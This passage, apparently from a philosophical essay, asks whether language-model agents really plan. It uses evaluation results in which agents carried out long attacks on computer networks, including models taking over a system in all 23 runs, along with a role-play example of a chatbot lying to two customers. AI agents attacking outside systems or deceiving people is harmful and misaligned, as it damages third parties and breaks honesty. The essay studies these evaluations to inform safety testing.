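Michael Bratman thinks planning takes more than expecting results and choosing accordingly. His *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats plans as commitments, which people need because they have little time to think and have to coordinate with others and with their own future actions. For example, a traveller from Trento who has booked a flight to Canberra does not decide again every morning whether to go. The traveller now has to work out how to get to the airport and can't plan a dinner in Milan that evening. A cancelled flight would be a reason to reconsider, but a passing wish to stay in bed would not normally be a good enough one.

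An agent that recalculated the best action from scratch at every moment could behave sensibly and still have no plan in Bratman's sense. A language-model agent seems close to this because the software runs the model again for every token, although each run can draw on stored results from earlier ones. The scaffold's prompt keeps the objective in the model's context, so an agent that works towards the same objective for 15 hours may be following an instruction it can reread at any time. Persistence is better evidence of commitment if the agent sticks to a route or intermediate aim that it chose itself.

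Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, show how a model can seem committed to a choice it has not made. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object for a game of 20 questions. The chatbot answers each question consistently and finally names, say, a teapot. If the user regenerates the last answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. Each answer had narrowed the range of objects it could name, but it had not chosen one at the start.

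According to a footnote in their paper, the chatbot could solve this problem by writing down an object where the user can't see it. Every later answer would then have to fit the note. Notes in an agent's context can similarly turn a passing preference into a plan that constrains its later actions. People also rely on diaries and lists, and it would be odd to say that a traveller with a written itinerary has no plan. But a note is a commitment only if the agent acts on it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should measure the blocks several times, then went ahead without doing so and gave no reason.

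Evaluators could test this with the method from the guessing game. Suppose an agent five hours into an attack has two equally good routes, and evaluators let it continue 20 times from the same point. If it takes the first route 18 times, it had probably already settled on that route. If removing a note about the route lowers the count to about 10, the commitment was stored in the note.

The published evidence covers only part of this. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 often continued its attack from a condensed summary of its history, so a written record could be enough to keep an attack going. However, the model might have devised the same attack again from the situation the summary described. In the best example of revision for a reason, the coordinating agent at Hugging Face appears to have abandoned the attack when the connection it needed turned out not to exist. By contrast, the agents that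 Luo and colleagues tested on a small grid often moved back and forth without making progress, as expected of a system that chooses again at each step and keeps no plan.

### Playing a planner

Shanahan and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from the guessing game. Like janus, they distinguish a base model from the characters in its text, and they think only the characters can even seem to have beliefs and goals. They compare the model to an improvising actor who keeps a range of possible characters open, just as the model keeps a range of objects open in the game. They describe this as "role-play all the way down", with no true self behind the characters.

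Some parts can't be played without the real ability, which is a problem for the view that an agent only plays the part of someone planning an intrusion. An actor can play a surgeon without being able to operate, because the audience sees only the gestures, but an actor who plays a chess master in a real game and keeps winning has to find good moves. A computer network is like the chess opponent, because it responds to the agent's commands and not to how convincing the performance is.

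One of Shanahan and colleagues' own examples supports this reply. A chatbot plays a dishonest car dealer with two customers, one who knows only the car's mileage and one who knows only its age. To play the part well, the chatbot has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. It therefore has to keep track of what each customer knows and choose its statements accordingly, whether or not it "really" wants to sell the car.

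A defender of the role-play account could reply that the moves might come from a script, as Jones's did. That is possible on a familiar puzzle but much less plausible on a network whose solution nobody had written down. The general rules in Block's hybrid machine could still explain the moves without planning, however planning is described, but that explanation does not depend on role-play.

Shanahan and colleagues also say that a chatbot acts, but not for itself. Planning does not require acting for oneself either, since a travel agent can plan a customer's holiday without wanting to go. The researchers concede that when role-play has real effects, for example through email, the distinction between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot".

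Role-play is more useful for explaining which goal an agent pursues and how easily that goal changes. A planner in a different role may use the same abilities for something else. This may partly explain why OpenAI's models attacked outside systems far less often when run with the instructions and software used in its products.

### Learning from results

Shanahan and colleagues limit their account to base models. They say it is unclear how well it applies after reinforcement learning, when the distinction between the model and its characters may start to break down. Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) gives a reason to think this kind of training matters.

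Butlin argues that reinforcement learning can turn a system into an agent, but supervised learning cannot. In supervised learning, a system learns from correct answers, as a base model learns from the true next token. Both kinds of system learn to produce particular outputs for particular inputs, which is enough for agency by the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria. Butlin distinguishes them because reinforcement learning depends on what an output leads to, so the resulting system can use the effect of its outputs on its later inputs to do well over a whole episode. A supervised system only learns to give better outputs for individual inputs.

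The distinction in Butlin's test for agency closely matches the one between teacher forcing and reward training. By this test, a model that has learned to complete hacking tasks through reward training is an agent, but a base model is not.

Base models don't fit this division neatly. The base version of Gemma sometimes planned a few tokens ahead, even though its outputs had never affected its inputs in training. It presumably learned this from text whose human authors had looked ahead. Butlin can still say that training never rewarded the model for the results of its outputs. But on that reading, the test is about how a system came to behave as it does, and a system that fails it may still plan over a short distance.

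Passing Butlin's test does not establish planning either. A reward-trained agent might read the error log first out of habit. It would then be exploiting the effects of its actions, as the test requires, without expecting anything from this particular log.

### The tests and the evidence

Evaluators can check five criteria drawn from these accounts. Interpretationists can be satisfied with the first three, while Block's argument and Goldstein and Levinstein's approach also call for evidence about the model's internals. Bratman's account adds persistence. The marks in the table are for long attacks by language-model agents, and "met" means that the agents showed the behaviour under test conditions, though foresight may not be the only explanation.

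The goal-change test is only partly met. Explicit prohibitions changed what models did, but the published tests did not replace an agent's goal halfway through an attack to see which intermediate steps it would drop. There is good evidence of internal representation from other tasks, such as rhyming, but none from an attack.

| Test | Evidence so far | Result for long attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the goal: does the agent drop steps that no longer help? | Prohibitions greatly reduced attacks in AISI's experiments; one coordinating agent apparently gave up an attack that could no longer help it | Partly met |
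| Recovering from failure: does it find another way? | Agents completed long attacks that allowed for many failed attempts; in Everitt and colleagues' tests, some older models coped well with random disruptions | Met |
| Unfamiliar settings: does it succeed where it cannot have memorised the solution? | The Astra models took over Zero Energy in all 23 completed runs, though nobody was defending it | Met |
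| Internal representation: does an expected later state inside the model affect earlier actions? | Researchers found this in rhymes and short programs, but did not look inside a model during an attack | Untested |
| Persistence: does it keep to a plan of its own and revise it for reasons? | Agents pursued objectives for many hours, but the objective and their notes stayed in the context | Partly met |
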